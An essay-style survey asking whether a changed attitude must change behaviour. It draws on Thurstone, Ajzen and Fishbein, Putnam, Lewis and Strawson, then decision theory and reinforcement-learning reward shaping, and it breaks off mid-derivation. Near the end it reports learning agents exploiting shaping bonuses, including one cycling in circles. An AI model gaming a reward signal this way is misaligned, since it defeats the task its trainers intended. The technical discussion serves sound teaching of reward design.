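# Must a changed attitude change behaviour?

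## The question, and the basic argument that behaviour need not follow attitude

An attitude is an agent's evaluation of something, such as liking it, valuing it, wanting it or preferring it to something else. The agent may be a person, an animal or an artificial system that selects actions. The object of the attitude may be a thing, a person, a kind of act or an outcome. When people stop liking a food or grow less fond of a friend, it is natural to expect their behaviour to change as well. The necessity claim is that whenever an agent's attitude toward an object changes, its behaviour toward that object must change too.

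Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, recount that early social psychologists defined their field as the scientific study of attitudes because they thought attitudes were the key to conduct. After the Second World War, researchers on persuasion assumed that changing an attitude would change behaviour, and few questioned this until many studies had found only weak correlations between attitudes and conduct. Another reason for doubt, which does not depend on those studies, comes from what an agent does when it chooses.

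A woman who likes her neighbour feeds his cat whenever he travels. She then overhears how he speaks to his elderly mother and comes to dislike him. The next time he goes away, she still feeds the cat, even though her attitude toward him has changed. Most people would not find this strange. Whether it refutes the claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour depends on what "must" means and which behaviour the claim is about.

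### Three readings of "must"

On the conceptual reading, the claim is true because of what attitudes are. Disliking a man is, at least in part, behaving differently toward him, so anyone who says "she dislikes him but treats him exactly as before" has misunderstood the word. The psychologist Gordon Allport came close to this view. In *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength*, Fazio points out that Allport included an influence on the person's responses in his definition of attitude, and asks whether an evaluation with no observable influence would then fail to be an attitude at all. Fazio's own model avoids this problem by treating an attitude as an association in memory, of varying strength, between an object and an evaluation. On that model, the woman dislikes the man as soon as the association exists, and how it affects her behaviour is a separate question.

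On the causal reading, a changed attitude always changes behaviour because of human psychology (or the machinery of some other agent), even though the meaning of "dislike" doesn't guarantee a change in conduct. The postwar persuasion researchers held this version of the claim, though most would presumably have accepted "usually" in place of "always".

The rational reading is about what an agent ought to do. On this reading, an agent whose attitude changes but whose behaviour does not is making a mistake, like a man who decides smoking is not worth the harm and then lights another cigarette.

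Different evidence would refute each of these readings. A single coherent story is enough to refute a conceptual claim, even if it never happened. Refuting a causal claim takes an actual case, and a defender who weakens the claim to "usually" can accept many such cases. People can fail to adjust their behaviour by mistake, so only cases in which the agent makes no mistake count against the rational claim. The woman with the cat seems to be a counterexample to all three claims in their strict form. Her story is coherent, and things like it happen. No one would call her irrational, because the cat is hungry and she said she would feed it.

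### Which behaviour

That verdict assumes that "behaviour" means what she actually did, and did for him. A defender of the necessity claim can dispute both parts.

One reply is that her dispositions have changed. A disposition is what an agent would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. If the neighbour invited her to dinner, she would now make an excuse, whereas last year she would have gone. The psychologist Louis Thurstone included this idea in his definition of attitude in *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931). He defined attitude as "the affect for or against a psychological object", where affect means appetite or aversion. He used the word to describe a person's "potential action toward the object", but only whether that action would be favourable or unfavourable. He added that a man with a negative attitude may be expected to act against the object "barring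 compromises in particular cases", and feeding the cat could be one such compromise.

Such a potential could be latent or already active. *Social Psychology*, an early textbook, quotes the philosopher John Dewey on the difference. The ordinary words "attitude" and "disposition" suggest something latent that needs an outside stimulus to become active. Dewey also considered that they might name forms of action already under way, which come into the open once some inhibiting tendency is removed. A glass's fragility is latent, while a compressed spring is already pushing against its catch. The woman's dislike might be of either kind. It may have no effect until the dinner invitation arrives, or it may already incline her to stop the feeding, with only her promise preventing her. In the second case, she would stop once she was released from the promise, without any new stimulus.

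The appeal to dispositions protects the necessity claim from the cat example, but makes the claim harder to test. If the neighbour never offers the woman dinner, nobody can observe her declining it. Murphy and Murphy, in *Experimental Social Psychology*, noted that their colleagues generally defined an attitude as a tendency toward overt behaviour, and then asked how anyone could be sure that the tendency existed if the behaviour never happened. They did not think a final answer was yet possible.

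A defender may also look for the change elsewhere. The woman may speak sharply about her neighbour to her sister, or feel relief when his car pulls out of the drive. This is behaviour, or close to it, but the necessity claim as stated is about conduct *toward* the attitude's object, in this case the neighbour. A defender who counts the conversation with the sister has moved to the weaker claim that a changed attitude must affect conduct somewhere.

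It is not always obvious what counts as behaviour toward an object. Filling the bowl is a favour to the neighbour, but it is also care for an animal and the keeping of a promise, so someone might say that it was never really behaviour toward the neighbour. That reply needs a rule for deciding which acts count. If the rule admitted only acts that she performs because of how she feels about him, the claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour would be true by definition. A fairer rule admits any act that the agent knows will affect the object, which includes filling the bowl.

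The claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest is that a change of attitude alters what the agent does toward the object of the attitude on every relevant occasion. The weakest requires only that it alter at least one disposition to act in some situation. The basic argument is an argument against the strong versions, and it is much less clear that it works against the weakest.

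### The basic argument

The argument has four steps.

1. On any occasion an agent chooses among acts, not among objects.
2. Which act it chooses depends on its attitude toward the object together with its beliefs, its other attitudes, the options open to it, their costs, and what it can control.
3. On some occasions these other factors lead to the same act across a range of attitudes toward the object.
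4. The agent's attitude can therefore change within that range while its act stays the same.

Step 1 is the simplest. The woman cannot choose or reject her neighbour, but she can choose whether to fill the cat's bowl. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen made this distinction central to their work from the 1970s on. Ajzen and colleagues distinguish general attitudes toward objects, such as Yosemite National Park or the Catholic Church, from attitudes toward performing a particular behaviour, such as visiting the park. The woman's dislike of her neighbour is a general attitude. Her approval of feeding his cat while he is away is an attitude toward a behaviour, and she may never have revised it.

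However, some choices are nearly choices among objects, and for those this step in the argument is weaker. Thurstone gave several hundred students a list of twenty nationalities arranged in pairs and asked them to underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with. Critics objected that a different question would have given a different result, so he distributed fifteen hundred forms with five versions of the question, including which nationality the student would rather have as a neighbour, do business with, or see his sister marry. The twenty nationalities ranked in the same order on all five. Although the students only answered on paper, the results suggest that when the role is fixed and only the object varies, general liking decides the answer. If the woman had to pick which of two neighbours to sit beside on a long bus ride, her dislike would probably decide it. Feeding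 the cat is a different sort of choice, because the options differ in so much besides the neighbour.

Step 2 has the longest history. Thurstone thought it quite conceivable that two men might have "the same degree or intensity of affect" toward an object while "their overt actions would take quite different forms". The actions would have in common only that they were "about equally favorable toward the object". Ajzen and colleagues give the example of two people with equally favourable attitudes to a church, one of whom gives it money while the other gives time, perhaps by organising a picnic.

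Leonard Doob reached a similar conclusion in 1947 from learning theory. He argued that a person learns an attitude toward an object and must also learn what to do when the object arouses that attitude. Two people may therefore share an attitude but have learned different responses to it. On his account, the woman who has just learned to dislike her neighbour has not yet learned what to do with his cat. Doob went further and concluded that "attitude" was not a proper scientific term and that psychologists should replace it with terms such as drive and habit strength. One can accept his distinction between the two kinds of learning without giving up the term.

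In 1957, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both made the point in general terms, as an objection to behaviourism (roughly, the view that talk about minds is talk about behaviour). What a person does depends on beliefs and desires together, so neither alone leads to any particular act. Suppose that the woman's dislike hardens into a wish to annoy her neighbour. If she thinks he dotes on the cat, the wish gives her a reason to leave the bowl empty. If she thinks he hopes the cat will leave for good, the same wish gives her a reason to feed it well.

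The remaining factors work in the same way. She is fond of the cat, and she cares about keeping her word. Nobody else has a key, so she cannot pass the job on, and refusing would mean an awkward conversation. Her behaviour also depends on what she can control. If snow blocked her door, she could not feed the cat, however warmly she felt about its owner.

Step 3 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the classic examples do not establish it. Thurstone's two men have the same attitude and act differently. The woman has different attitudes, before and after, and acts the same. The possibility of her case does not follow from the possibility of theirs. Suppose that the amount of help a person gives were simply the sum of two quantities, liking and sense of duty:

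help = liking + duty

Two people with equal liking could then give different amounts of help, as Thurstone said. But any change in one person's liking, with duty held constant, would change the help that person gave. Thurstone's remark about the two men and the necessity claim would therefore both be true.

A change in attitude can leave behaviour the same because people usually have fewer options than degrees of attitude. Liking comes in many degrees, but the woman either feeds the cat or does not. If there are more degrees of liking than acts to choose from, at least two degrees must go with the same act, and a change from one to the other will not change what she does. Behaviour can also stay the same because something else changes at the same time and makes up the difference. For example, she may come to like the neighbour less in the same months in which she grows attached to the cat,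 so she keeps feeding it.

A defender can answer that the act only looks the same because the description is crude. Perhaps she now fills the bowl a little faster, or no longer waters his plants while she is there. This may well be true of her, but it is a guess about human psychology, so it supports at most the causal reading. The concept of dislike doesn't require her to fill the bowl faster, and she makes no mistake if she doesn't.

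It is more reasonable to expect conduct to follow an attitude toward the act itself. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (Ajzen and Fishbein, 1977) analysed attitudes and behaviour into four elements: target, action, context and time. Its review of the research found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour corresponded closely in at least target and action. The woman's dislike has a target but no particular action, whereas her behaviour is a specific action in a specific kitchen in June. The attitude that corresponds to it is her attitude toward feeding this cat while its owner is away, and that did not change. Even a change in that attitude would not have to change her behaviour, since on the theory that Ajzen and Fishbein went on to develop, what a person does also depends on what she thinks others expect of her and on how far she believes the act is within her control.

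### Preferences, utilities and policies

In economics and decision theory, a *stated preference* is what an agent says it prefers when asked, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers it prefers from its choices. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, giving higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it can meet.

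In these terms, the woman's stated preference is for her neighbour to move away. Her revealed preference is for feeding the cat over not feeding it, which tells an observer very little about what she thinks of the man. If only revealed preferences count as preferences, the necessity claim is trivially true of preferences between acts, because a change in such a preference is a change in choice. But that view leaves no way to describe what happened to her in the spring. With a utility function, one can say that the outcome "cat fed, promise kept, neighbour pleased" has lost some of its value for her but still ranks above the outcome in which the cat goes hungry.

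Her conduct in June has not changed, but her policy has, because she would now act differently if he asked her to dinner. An agent whose attitude changed while its whole policy stayed the same would be a much more serious counterexample.

### What a counterexample must meet

A case counts against the necessity claim only if the attitude really changed and the agent had an occasion on which the change could have shown. Some of Thurstone's experiments establish the change but not whether there was such an occasion. In Genoa, Illinois, 131 schoolchildren filled in a form comparing nationalities, saw the film *Four Sons* a few days later, and filled in the form again the next morning. The film had made them much friendlier toward Germans. A child who met no German in the following weeks, and had no decision to make that concerned one, would have behaved toward Germans exactly as before, but this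 would not count against the claim. The occasion also has to come before the change fades. When Thurstone's group repeated the measurements in several towns after four or five months, attitudes had typically gone about halfway back to where they started, although in one town the effect had not faded at all.

A changed attitude has an occasion to show in behaviour when the agent could act differently, the agent knows this, and the object of the attitude makes some difference to what is at stake. Unlike a woman locked out of the neighbour's house, the woman with the key has such an occasion. She could have left the cat's bowl empty, and someone who shared her new opinion of the neighbour but had no fondness for cats and little regard for promises might have done so.

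It is harder to establish that the attitude really changed. Thurstone warned that a shift in a person's score may be partly an error of the instrument, and he wanted that error measured before anyone claimed a change. People also misreport what they feel, out of courtesy or fear. Thurstone had already argued in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928) that actions are no safer a guide, giving the example of a politician who is hospitable in public and tells a close friend what he really thinks. He treated both words and deeds as only indices of attitude, as a thermometer reading is an index of a room's temperature. An investigator can trust them to the extent that they agree. Thurstone accepted that the concept of attitude would be in trouble if what people said had no relation to what they did. His view therefore allows that some cases are like the woman's, but not that all are.

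If the only evidence of a changed attitude were conduct toward its object, no case could show the attitude changing while that conduct stayed the same. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as what the woman tells her sister. But telling her sister is also behaviour. A well-documented case can therefore refute the claim that behaviour *toward the object* must change, but its evidence can never show that a changed attitude made no difference to behaviour of any kind.

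## Pain and desire without outward signs

Philosophers have tested the conceptual reading on invented creatures, since one coherent story can refute it. The philosopher stipulates what the creatures feel, so nobody has to infer it from their behaviour. Most of the dispute is about whether the stories make sense, which cannot be stipulated.

The best-known of these creatures come from an attack on logical behaviourism, a strict form of behaviourism. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, traced the doctrine to the Vienna positivists of about 1930, who modelled it on the logic of numbers. Whitehead and Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, and likewise for the other numbers, so that statements about numbers became statements about sets. The positivists hoped to translate talk of pains and wishes into talk of actual and possible behaviour in the same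 way. Nobody carried out the translation, and by the 1960s its defenders had retreated to two weaker theses. The first was that statements about minds entail some statements about behaviour because of what the words mean. The second was that an exact translation fails only for superficial reasons, such as the greater ambiguity of mental words.

The necessity claim depends on the entailments. If liking someone entailed one kind of conduct and disliking him entailed another, a change from liking to disliking would have to change conduct.

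Putnam denied that being in pain entails any particular behaviour. He compared "pain" to the name of a disease. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms, but after discovering the virus they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio. On Putnam's view, "polio" had always stood for whatever normally caused the symptoms. "Pain" likewise stands for what normally causes wincing and crying out, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

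### Super-spartans and X-worlders

Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They do not wince, clench their fists or sweat. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they hide it for ideological reasons, which they admit takes a great effort of will. If they mention a pain at all, they do so in a pleasant, even voice. Putnam meant the story to refute the claim that pain in adults entails the usual non-verbal signs.

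A behaviourist can still try to connect the super-spartans' pain to other things. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks 2006) lists three: what the super-spartans say, how their children behave before training, and what causes their pain. Putnam removed these as well. He supposed that after millions of years the super-spartans' children are born already speaking the language and sharing the code, so the community has no untrained pain behaviour left. Suppose a behaviourist then denies that they feel pain, but one adult gives up the code, starts to groan as ordinary people do, and reports that his pains are no worse than before. The behaviourist would have to say that this one man had made it proper to ascribe pain to his whole species, and that it would have been improper if he had never lived. As for causes, one can imagine a species that feels pain only in a magnetic field that does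 it no damage.

Putnam's "X-worlders" have been super-spartans for so long that they no longer even admit to having pains, and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think, "If it goes on one minute longer I shall scream", and then go on chatting. If this story is coherent, Putnam concluded, the bare statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behaviour, not even about what they would normally or probably do. Pain is a sensation rather than an attitude, but the X-worlders also dislike their pain, and the dislike can grow from mild to desperate without any change in what they do.

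Speaks asks his students why an imaginary community should show anything about actual people. It can because logical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning, and the word "pain" means the same whether it is applied to imaginary people or actual ones. The X-worlders are therefore relevant to the conceptual reading but, because they are imaginary, not to the causal reading.

A behaviourist may object that the story is empty because nobody could tell X-worlders from people who do not know what pain is. Putnam replied that nobody could tell them apart *by overt behaviour*, but that investigators might look at their brains. He conceded that a correlation would prove little, since an electrical spike that accompanies pain in ordinary people might not accompany it in X-worlders. He therefore imagined that human brains emit a new kind of wave, which a simple scheme decodes into a person's unspoken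 thoughts. If the same scheme decoded the waves from X-worlders' brains into coherent complaints about pain, nobody could attribute this to chance. Astronomers reason in this way when they infer from the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, without heating cadmium there to check. Further evidence could still overturn the conclusion, such as a second set of waves that decoded into the X-worlders' glee at having fooled the Earthlings.

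This reply also bears on the problem of evidence, because Putnam's waves would be non-behavioural evidence of an attitude, whereas what the woman with the cat told her sister was behaviour.

In *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, Hocutt replies that Putnam's argument counts against a view few behaviourists held, that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. With few exceptions, behaviourists claimed that being in one state rather than another makes a discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. Super-spartans easily meet that condition, because when someone touches them with a hot poker, they will say that it hurts.

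Hocutt has an answer to the harder case of the X-worlders. In Dewey's terms, the X-worlder's scream is already under way, and he suppresses it only because of the code. If he gave up the code, he would scream when in pain and not otherwise. An observer could find this out from a convert like the one Putnam himself describes. The X-worlders don't refute Hocutt's version of behaviourism, provided that giving up a code is a fair test of what someone is disposed to do. But on this version, there is no longer any particular behaviour that a person in pain must show.

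### Lewis's madman

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", the philosopher David Lewis described a madman who does not hide his pain, but whose pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. He is not at all inclined to stop or prevent it. Lewis paired him with a Martian, whose pain has the usual causes and effects but a quite different physical basis. In *Mad Pain Martian Pain*, Alter, Howell and Kind ask how a physicalist theory can account for both.

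Lewis's solution was to identify pain by its typical role in a population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that, in people generally, results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance. Schwitzgebel's blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists four considerations Lewis used to pick the right population: it should be us, since "pain" is our word; the individual should belong to it; he should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. An ordinary person in pain meets all four. The Martian is typical of his species, but it is not ours. The madman is exceptional among humans, but Lewis thought that being human was enough.

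Lewis's account of pain, often read as a defence of the tie between mental states and behaviour, keeps that tie for populations but drops it for individuals. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) corrects his earlier account of how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, because that account considered the person in isolation. If desires work as pain does, one man's liking for his neighbour could change without the usual effect on his conduct, so long as states of that kind have their usual effects in most people. This doesn't support the claim that a changed attitude must change behaviour in every agent.

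Lewis did not think he had left out the feeling. Lewis (1983), *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, says that part of pain's causal role is to give rise to the judgement that one is in pain. X-worlders silently make that judgement all the time, so pain keeps some of its causal role even in a whole population of them.

If one person's mental state depends on what is normal in others, then killing enough of a population could relieve a survivor's pain without touching him, by changing what is typical in that population. Schwitzgebel's post takes its title from this odd consequence. Elliott's draft *Of Mice and Madmen* argues for a further problem: swapping one individual's states for another's leaves the population's statistics unchanged, so Lewis's method would let an interpreter assign anyone any consistent set of beliefs and desires. Elliott does not offer this as a reason to reject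 Lewis's general approach, but it does suggest that what an individual wants must depend at least partly on how that individual works.

### The weather watchers

Putnam allowed that there might be logical reasons why a creature in pain must *want* to avoid it. He said this would not help a behaviourist, because a want, like a pain, is not a piece of behaviour. But many philosophers since have thought that a want is a disposition to behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), this is the most widely held theory of desire. As Michael Smith states it, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes tics. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she does not do it in order to bring anything about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, notes that this kind of account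 identifies desire by its role alongside belief, not by any feeling.

If Smith is right, a change of desire is a change of disposition, so the weakest version of the necessity claim is true of desires by definition.

Galen Strawson's weather watchers, from his book *Mental Reality* (1994), are a counterexample to the claim that a changed attitude must change dispositions to behave. They are intelligent creatures, "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather", with sensations, beliefs, emotions and desires. They lack the physiology for any sort of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. If one of them has always longed for sun and gradually comes to prefer rain, her attitude changes but her dispositions to behave do not, because she has none. This counts against the claim about dispositions, which does not depend on her having an occasion to act. It is not evidence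 against a claim about what agents do when an occasion arises, because she never has one.

Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, follows Strawson in denying that she has a hidden disposition to move into the rain just because she would do so if she had legs. The conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, a heap of chemicals with the composition of Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, provided that someone first assembled it into Milligan. A paralysed person is different because he is already an agent and would try to move, and part of his frustration is that his attempts fail.

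Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who defend a dispositional theory, deny that the weather watchers desire anything. The Atheist Ethicist blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes their condition that a person can't desire an outcome if she thinks nothing she could do would help bring it about. As worded, this doesn't exclude a watcher who has never considered the question, so their denial rests mainly on their underlying thesis that a desire is a disposition to act. They add that nobody desires what she thinks is already the case. The post objects that desires would then come and go as beliefs change. A woman who wants there to be a God would lose that desire when she came to believe in one, and inexplicably regain it if she later lost her faith. It is simpler to suppose that she had the desire throughout, just as a magnetic field persists when nobody has a working compass.

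The same post concedes that nobody would have reason to ascribe desires to real weather watchers, since people ascribe desires to explain actions. That point concerns evidence and does not make the story incoherent. Even if Döring and Eker were right about the word "desire", that would not save the necessity claim, which also covers liking and preferring. The watcher who enjoys the rain more than the sun seems to like it more, whether or not she can be said to desire it.

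### Desires that no act can serve

Strawson's creatures are remote from human life, but some human desires also have nothing to do with action. Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* gives the example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being told to. Anything she did to produce the apology would spoil it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

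Milligan gives many more examples, such as wanting the sun to shine on some date in the far future, wanting the universe to have one basic make-up rather than another, and wanting the past to have been different. Some of these desires are deep. Bereaved people want the dead back, and this typically makes them act, though not in ways that could bring the dead back. Milligan's better examples are whimsical desires, which concern something the person does not value in itself and does not need for life to go well. The obvious objection is that these are idle fancies rather than desires.

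He answers with a story about two friends. X has written a paper claiming that Torter, a strange stuff on a distant planet, is H2O. Y has no interest in the chemistry of distant planets, but he badly wants X to be right, so once he understands the paper, he wants Torter to be H2O. This desire has a "borrowed seriousness". Y can do nothing to change what Torter is, and because he doesn't care about the question itself, he has no frustration to act on.

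A dispositional theorist may say that Y would act if he came to believe that some act would help. Milligan rules this out by adding that triggering conditions cannot include changes in what a person thinks desirable, or in which acts she thinks would bring it about. Without the first part of this limit, he says, Gandhi would count as disposed to mass murder, since he would presumably have tried it if he had come to think it desirable and thought the right conditions had arisen. The second part is less convincing. A thirsty hiker who does not know there is a spring behind the next rock would surely go to it if she knew, and learning where the water is would not make her a different sort of person. Milligan would say that she has only a disposition to acquire a disposition. He traces the complaint that this distinction is a quibble to Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998),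 and answers that ethics needs it, because a man disposed to murder is worse than one who might become so.

The Gandhi example is too different to threaten Hocutt's answer about the X-worlders, who would scream only after giving up a belief about what is proper. A new belief would have had to create a wish to kill in Gandhi, whereas the X-worlders already have the urge to scream and would only have to give up the belief that restrains it.

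Milligan goes too far in concluding that Y may have his desire with no disposition to act at all. If Y falls out with X and starts to hope that Torter is *not* H2O, he will grumble at results that he would once have telephoned to congratulate X on. Roughley's list of the typical effects of wanting something includes trying to find out whether it has happened and talking about it, and neither requires any power to bring it about. Whimsical desires refute Smith's formula, if one accepts Milligan's limits, but they do not refute Hocutt's looser requirement.

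### Listlessness

The philosophers Michael Stocker and Alfred Mele described people who still hold their values but lose the motivation to act on them. In Mele's example, a woman has helped her ailing uncle for years because she believes she ought to. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she becomes clinically depressed. She still believes she ought to help him but has no motivation to do it. Stocker thought that tiredness, apathy and despair could all have this effect.

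Here conduct has changed without a change in evaluation, the reverse of what could happen in the earlier cases. This is compatible with the necessity claim, which leaves open what else may change behaviour. Listlessness instead refutes the claim that a person who stops acting on a value must have stopped holding it. Her uncle would be wrong to infer from her absence that she no longer thinks he matters.

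Her story does test the necessity claim if we add one detail. Suppose that during her depression she learns that her uncle once swindled her husband, and she decides that she owes her uncle nothing. Her attitude has changed, but she stays at home just as she did before. Even so, she is now disposed to stay away from him after she recovers, when otherwise she would have gone back to helping him.

Philosophers who want to keep valuing connected to motivation can account for the woman's case. Smith (1989) describes a family of theories on which something's value depends on a disposition to take a favourable attitude toward it under suitable conditions, and a defender can say that severe depression is not a suitable condition. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, which is different from believing that it is good. On their view, the woman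 could still believe that helping her uncle is good after it has stopped appearing good to her.

### Attitudes as broad patterns

Another possibility is that she only partly values helping her uncle. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, holds that having an attitude mainly means matching, closely enough, the tendencies that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. For example, valuing one's marriage means willingly putting time into it, reacting with alarm if one's spouse seems to grow distant, and not seriously considering an affair. Saying that one values it is a small part of the pattern. Unlike behaviourists, who counted only outward behaviour, Schwitzgebel gives private thoughts and feelings equal weight. Owens (2014) defends a similar view and argues that Gilbert Ryle, whom many regard as a behaviourist, was not one.

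A person can fit such a pattern imperfectly. In an example of Schwitzgebel's, Alfred owes his career partly to an older colleague. He tells his wife that he is grateful, and sometimes feels it, but at other times he resents the connection and believes he would have risen anyway. Schwitzgebel says that Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and thinks that once someone has described Alfred's various tendencies there is nothing further to find out. The depressed woman may be a similar case, because she has the belief and perhaps the guilt, but not the motivation.

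Schwitzgebel's account does set a limit. He imagines Andi, whose brain contains whatever some theory says is enough for believing that giraffes are born six feet tall. But she would guess three feet if asked, and would be astonished to hear otherwise, so he denies that she has the belief. This is close to the opposite of Lewis's verdict on the madman, and it is more plausible for attitudes. If nothing had changed in how a woman would act, think or feel, it is hard to see how she could have come to dislike her neighbour, even if most people in the same brain state do dislike someone.

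Unlike Andi, the weather watcher who comes to prefer rain has changed in her thoughts and feelings. Roughley imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have also lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them. He admits that people might not call this "wanting" in the everyday sense, but a creature whose standard was sun would still differ in its pattern of thought from one whose standard was rain.

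The super-spartans alone are enough to refute a strict link between an attitude and one kind of behaviour. A link to *some* disposition to act fits the cases much better. The X-worlder, Milligan's Y and the depressed woman would all behave differently in some circumstances if their attitudes changed. Only the weather watchers would not, because they cannot act at all. A defender can therefore limit the claim to beings that can act, which is reasonable enough for a claim about agents. But if the weather watchers have attitudes, the concept of an attitude does not itself require any tie to action, and the defender needs some other reason to think that every agent's attitudes are tied to action. The disposition may also show itself only in very remote circumstances. An X-worlder, for example, might scream only if he abandoned the beliefs of a lifetime.

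## An agent whose utilities change while its best choice stays the same

The utilities of an agent in decision theory can change a great deal without changing anything it does. The agent assigns a utility to every outcome and always takes the act with the highest expected utility, so its attitudes are tied to its acts about as closely as possible. It never gets depressed, has no code of silence to keep, and is free to act. If a changed attitude had to change behaviour anywhere, one would expect it to do so here. We can calculate exactly when it doesn't.

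### A change within the margin

Suppose an agent owns a vase, which it can keep, sell or break. Keeping the vase is worth 10 to the agent, selling it 6 and breaking it 0, so the agent keeps it. Then the agent tires of the vase a little, and the value of keeping it falls to 7. Since 7 is more than 6, the agent still keeps the vase.

The agent keeps the vase if keeping it is worth more than the threshold of 6, the value of the best alternative. At exactly 6 it has no reason to prefer either act, and below 6 it sells. The gap in value between the best act and the next best is the agent's margin, which was 4 at the start. The agent's liking for the vase could have fallen by any amount less than 4, or risen by any amount, without changing what it did. Changes in several utilities can together reduce the margin. If the value of keeping falls by 2 while the value of selling rises by 2, both reach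 8 and the margin is zero.

This example counts against the rational reading of the necessity claim. An owner who sold the vase when keeping it was worth 7 would get only 6. So as long as keeping the vase is still worth more than selling it, changing one's behaviour would be a mistake.

The same reasoning works when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a vase left on the shelf will fall and break. The expected utility of keeping it is then

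0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

before the owner tires of it, and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 afterwards. Both are above 6, so the owner keeps the vase in either case, though only just in the second. In general, if the vase survives with probability p and an intact vase is worth v, the owner keeps it when p × v is more than 6. With a 10% risk, v has to be above about 6.67, so the risk has raised the threshold.

There are more utility functions than policies, just as there are more degrees of liking than acts. An agent that faces ten situations, with three possible acts in each, has only 59,049 policies that always take the same act in the same situation, so infinitely many utility functions must share an optimal policy. The vase owner, unlike the woman with the cat, can therefore keep its whole policy, as long as the policy only has to cover situations its environment can produce.

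### The same preferences in other numbers

A change in utilities, however large, also leaves every choice the same if it multiplies all the utilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. Doubling the owner's original utilities and adding 5 to each makes the utility of keeping the vase 25, selling it 17 and breaking it 5. With the 10% risk, keeping it now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23, which is twice the old 9 plus 5. This is still higher than the 17 for selling.

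A change of this form is a positive affine transformation:

u′ = a × u + b, where a is greater than 0

The expected value of u′ is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the gamble with the highest expected utility before the change still has the highest afterwards. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit works the same way, so the hottest day of the year is the same on both scales.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that no other change preserves all preferences among gambles. Squaring the owner's utilities, for example, gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the three outcomes in the same order. But if the vase has only an even chance of surviving on the shelf, squaring changes the owner's choice. With the original utilities, keeping the vase has an expected utility of 5, which is less than the 6 from selling, so the owner would sell it. With the squared utilities, the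 owner would keep it, since 50 is more than 36.

The fall from 10 to 7 is not an affine change either. At 10, the owner would give up a guaranteed sale for a gamble between keeping and breaking the vase if the chance of keeping it were above 60%. At 7, the owner would need a chance above about 86%. The owner's preferences have changed, even though it still makes the same choice about the vase on its shelf.

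On this theory, it makes no sense to ask whether an agent has come to care twice as much about everything. Yet people do sometimes seem to care less about everything at once, and it affects what they do. Shrinking all of the depressed woman's utilities to a tenth of their size would not explain why she stopped helping her uncle, because an expected-utility agent would go on helping him exactly as before. If depression works through utilities at all, it must shrink some of them more than others, perhaps by taking away the value of the visit while leaving the effort of getting out of bed just as unpleasant.

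### Rewards that cancel out along the way

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Researchers usually assign rewards to single steps rather than utilities to whole outcomes, and the agent tries to make the discounted sum of its rewards large. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and one two steps later for 0.81.

Adding the same number to every reward can change what the agent does when routes differ in length. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. One route gives a reward of 5 on its only step, another gives 0 and then 5, and no rewards follow the end of either route. The routes are worth 5 and 4.5, so the agent takes the first. If 1 is added to the reward for every step, they are worth 6 and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the agent takes the second because it has more steps.

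This matters to people who train such agents, because they often add rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that gains 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gains 2 and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 each time, and without discounting the agent does better to repeat this forever than to finish. Randløv and Alstrøm saw something similar in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for cycling toward a goal but didn't punish it for cycling away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

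Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, with a potential of 0 for any state that ends the task. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the trainer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. In effect, the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

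To see why this never changes the best policy, let Q(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes act a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Suppose that the agent passes through states s, s′, s″ and so on. After discounting, the added rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- second step: γ²Φ(s″) − γΦ(s′)
- third step: γ³Φ(s‴) − γ²Φ(s″)

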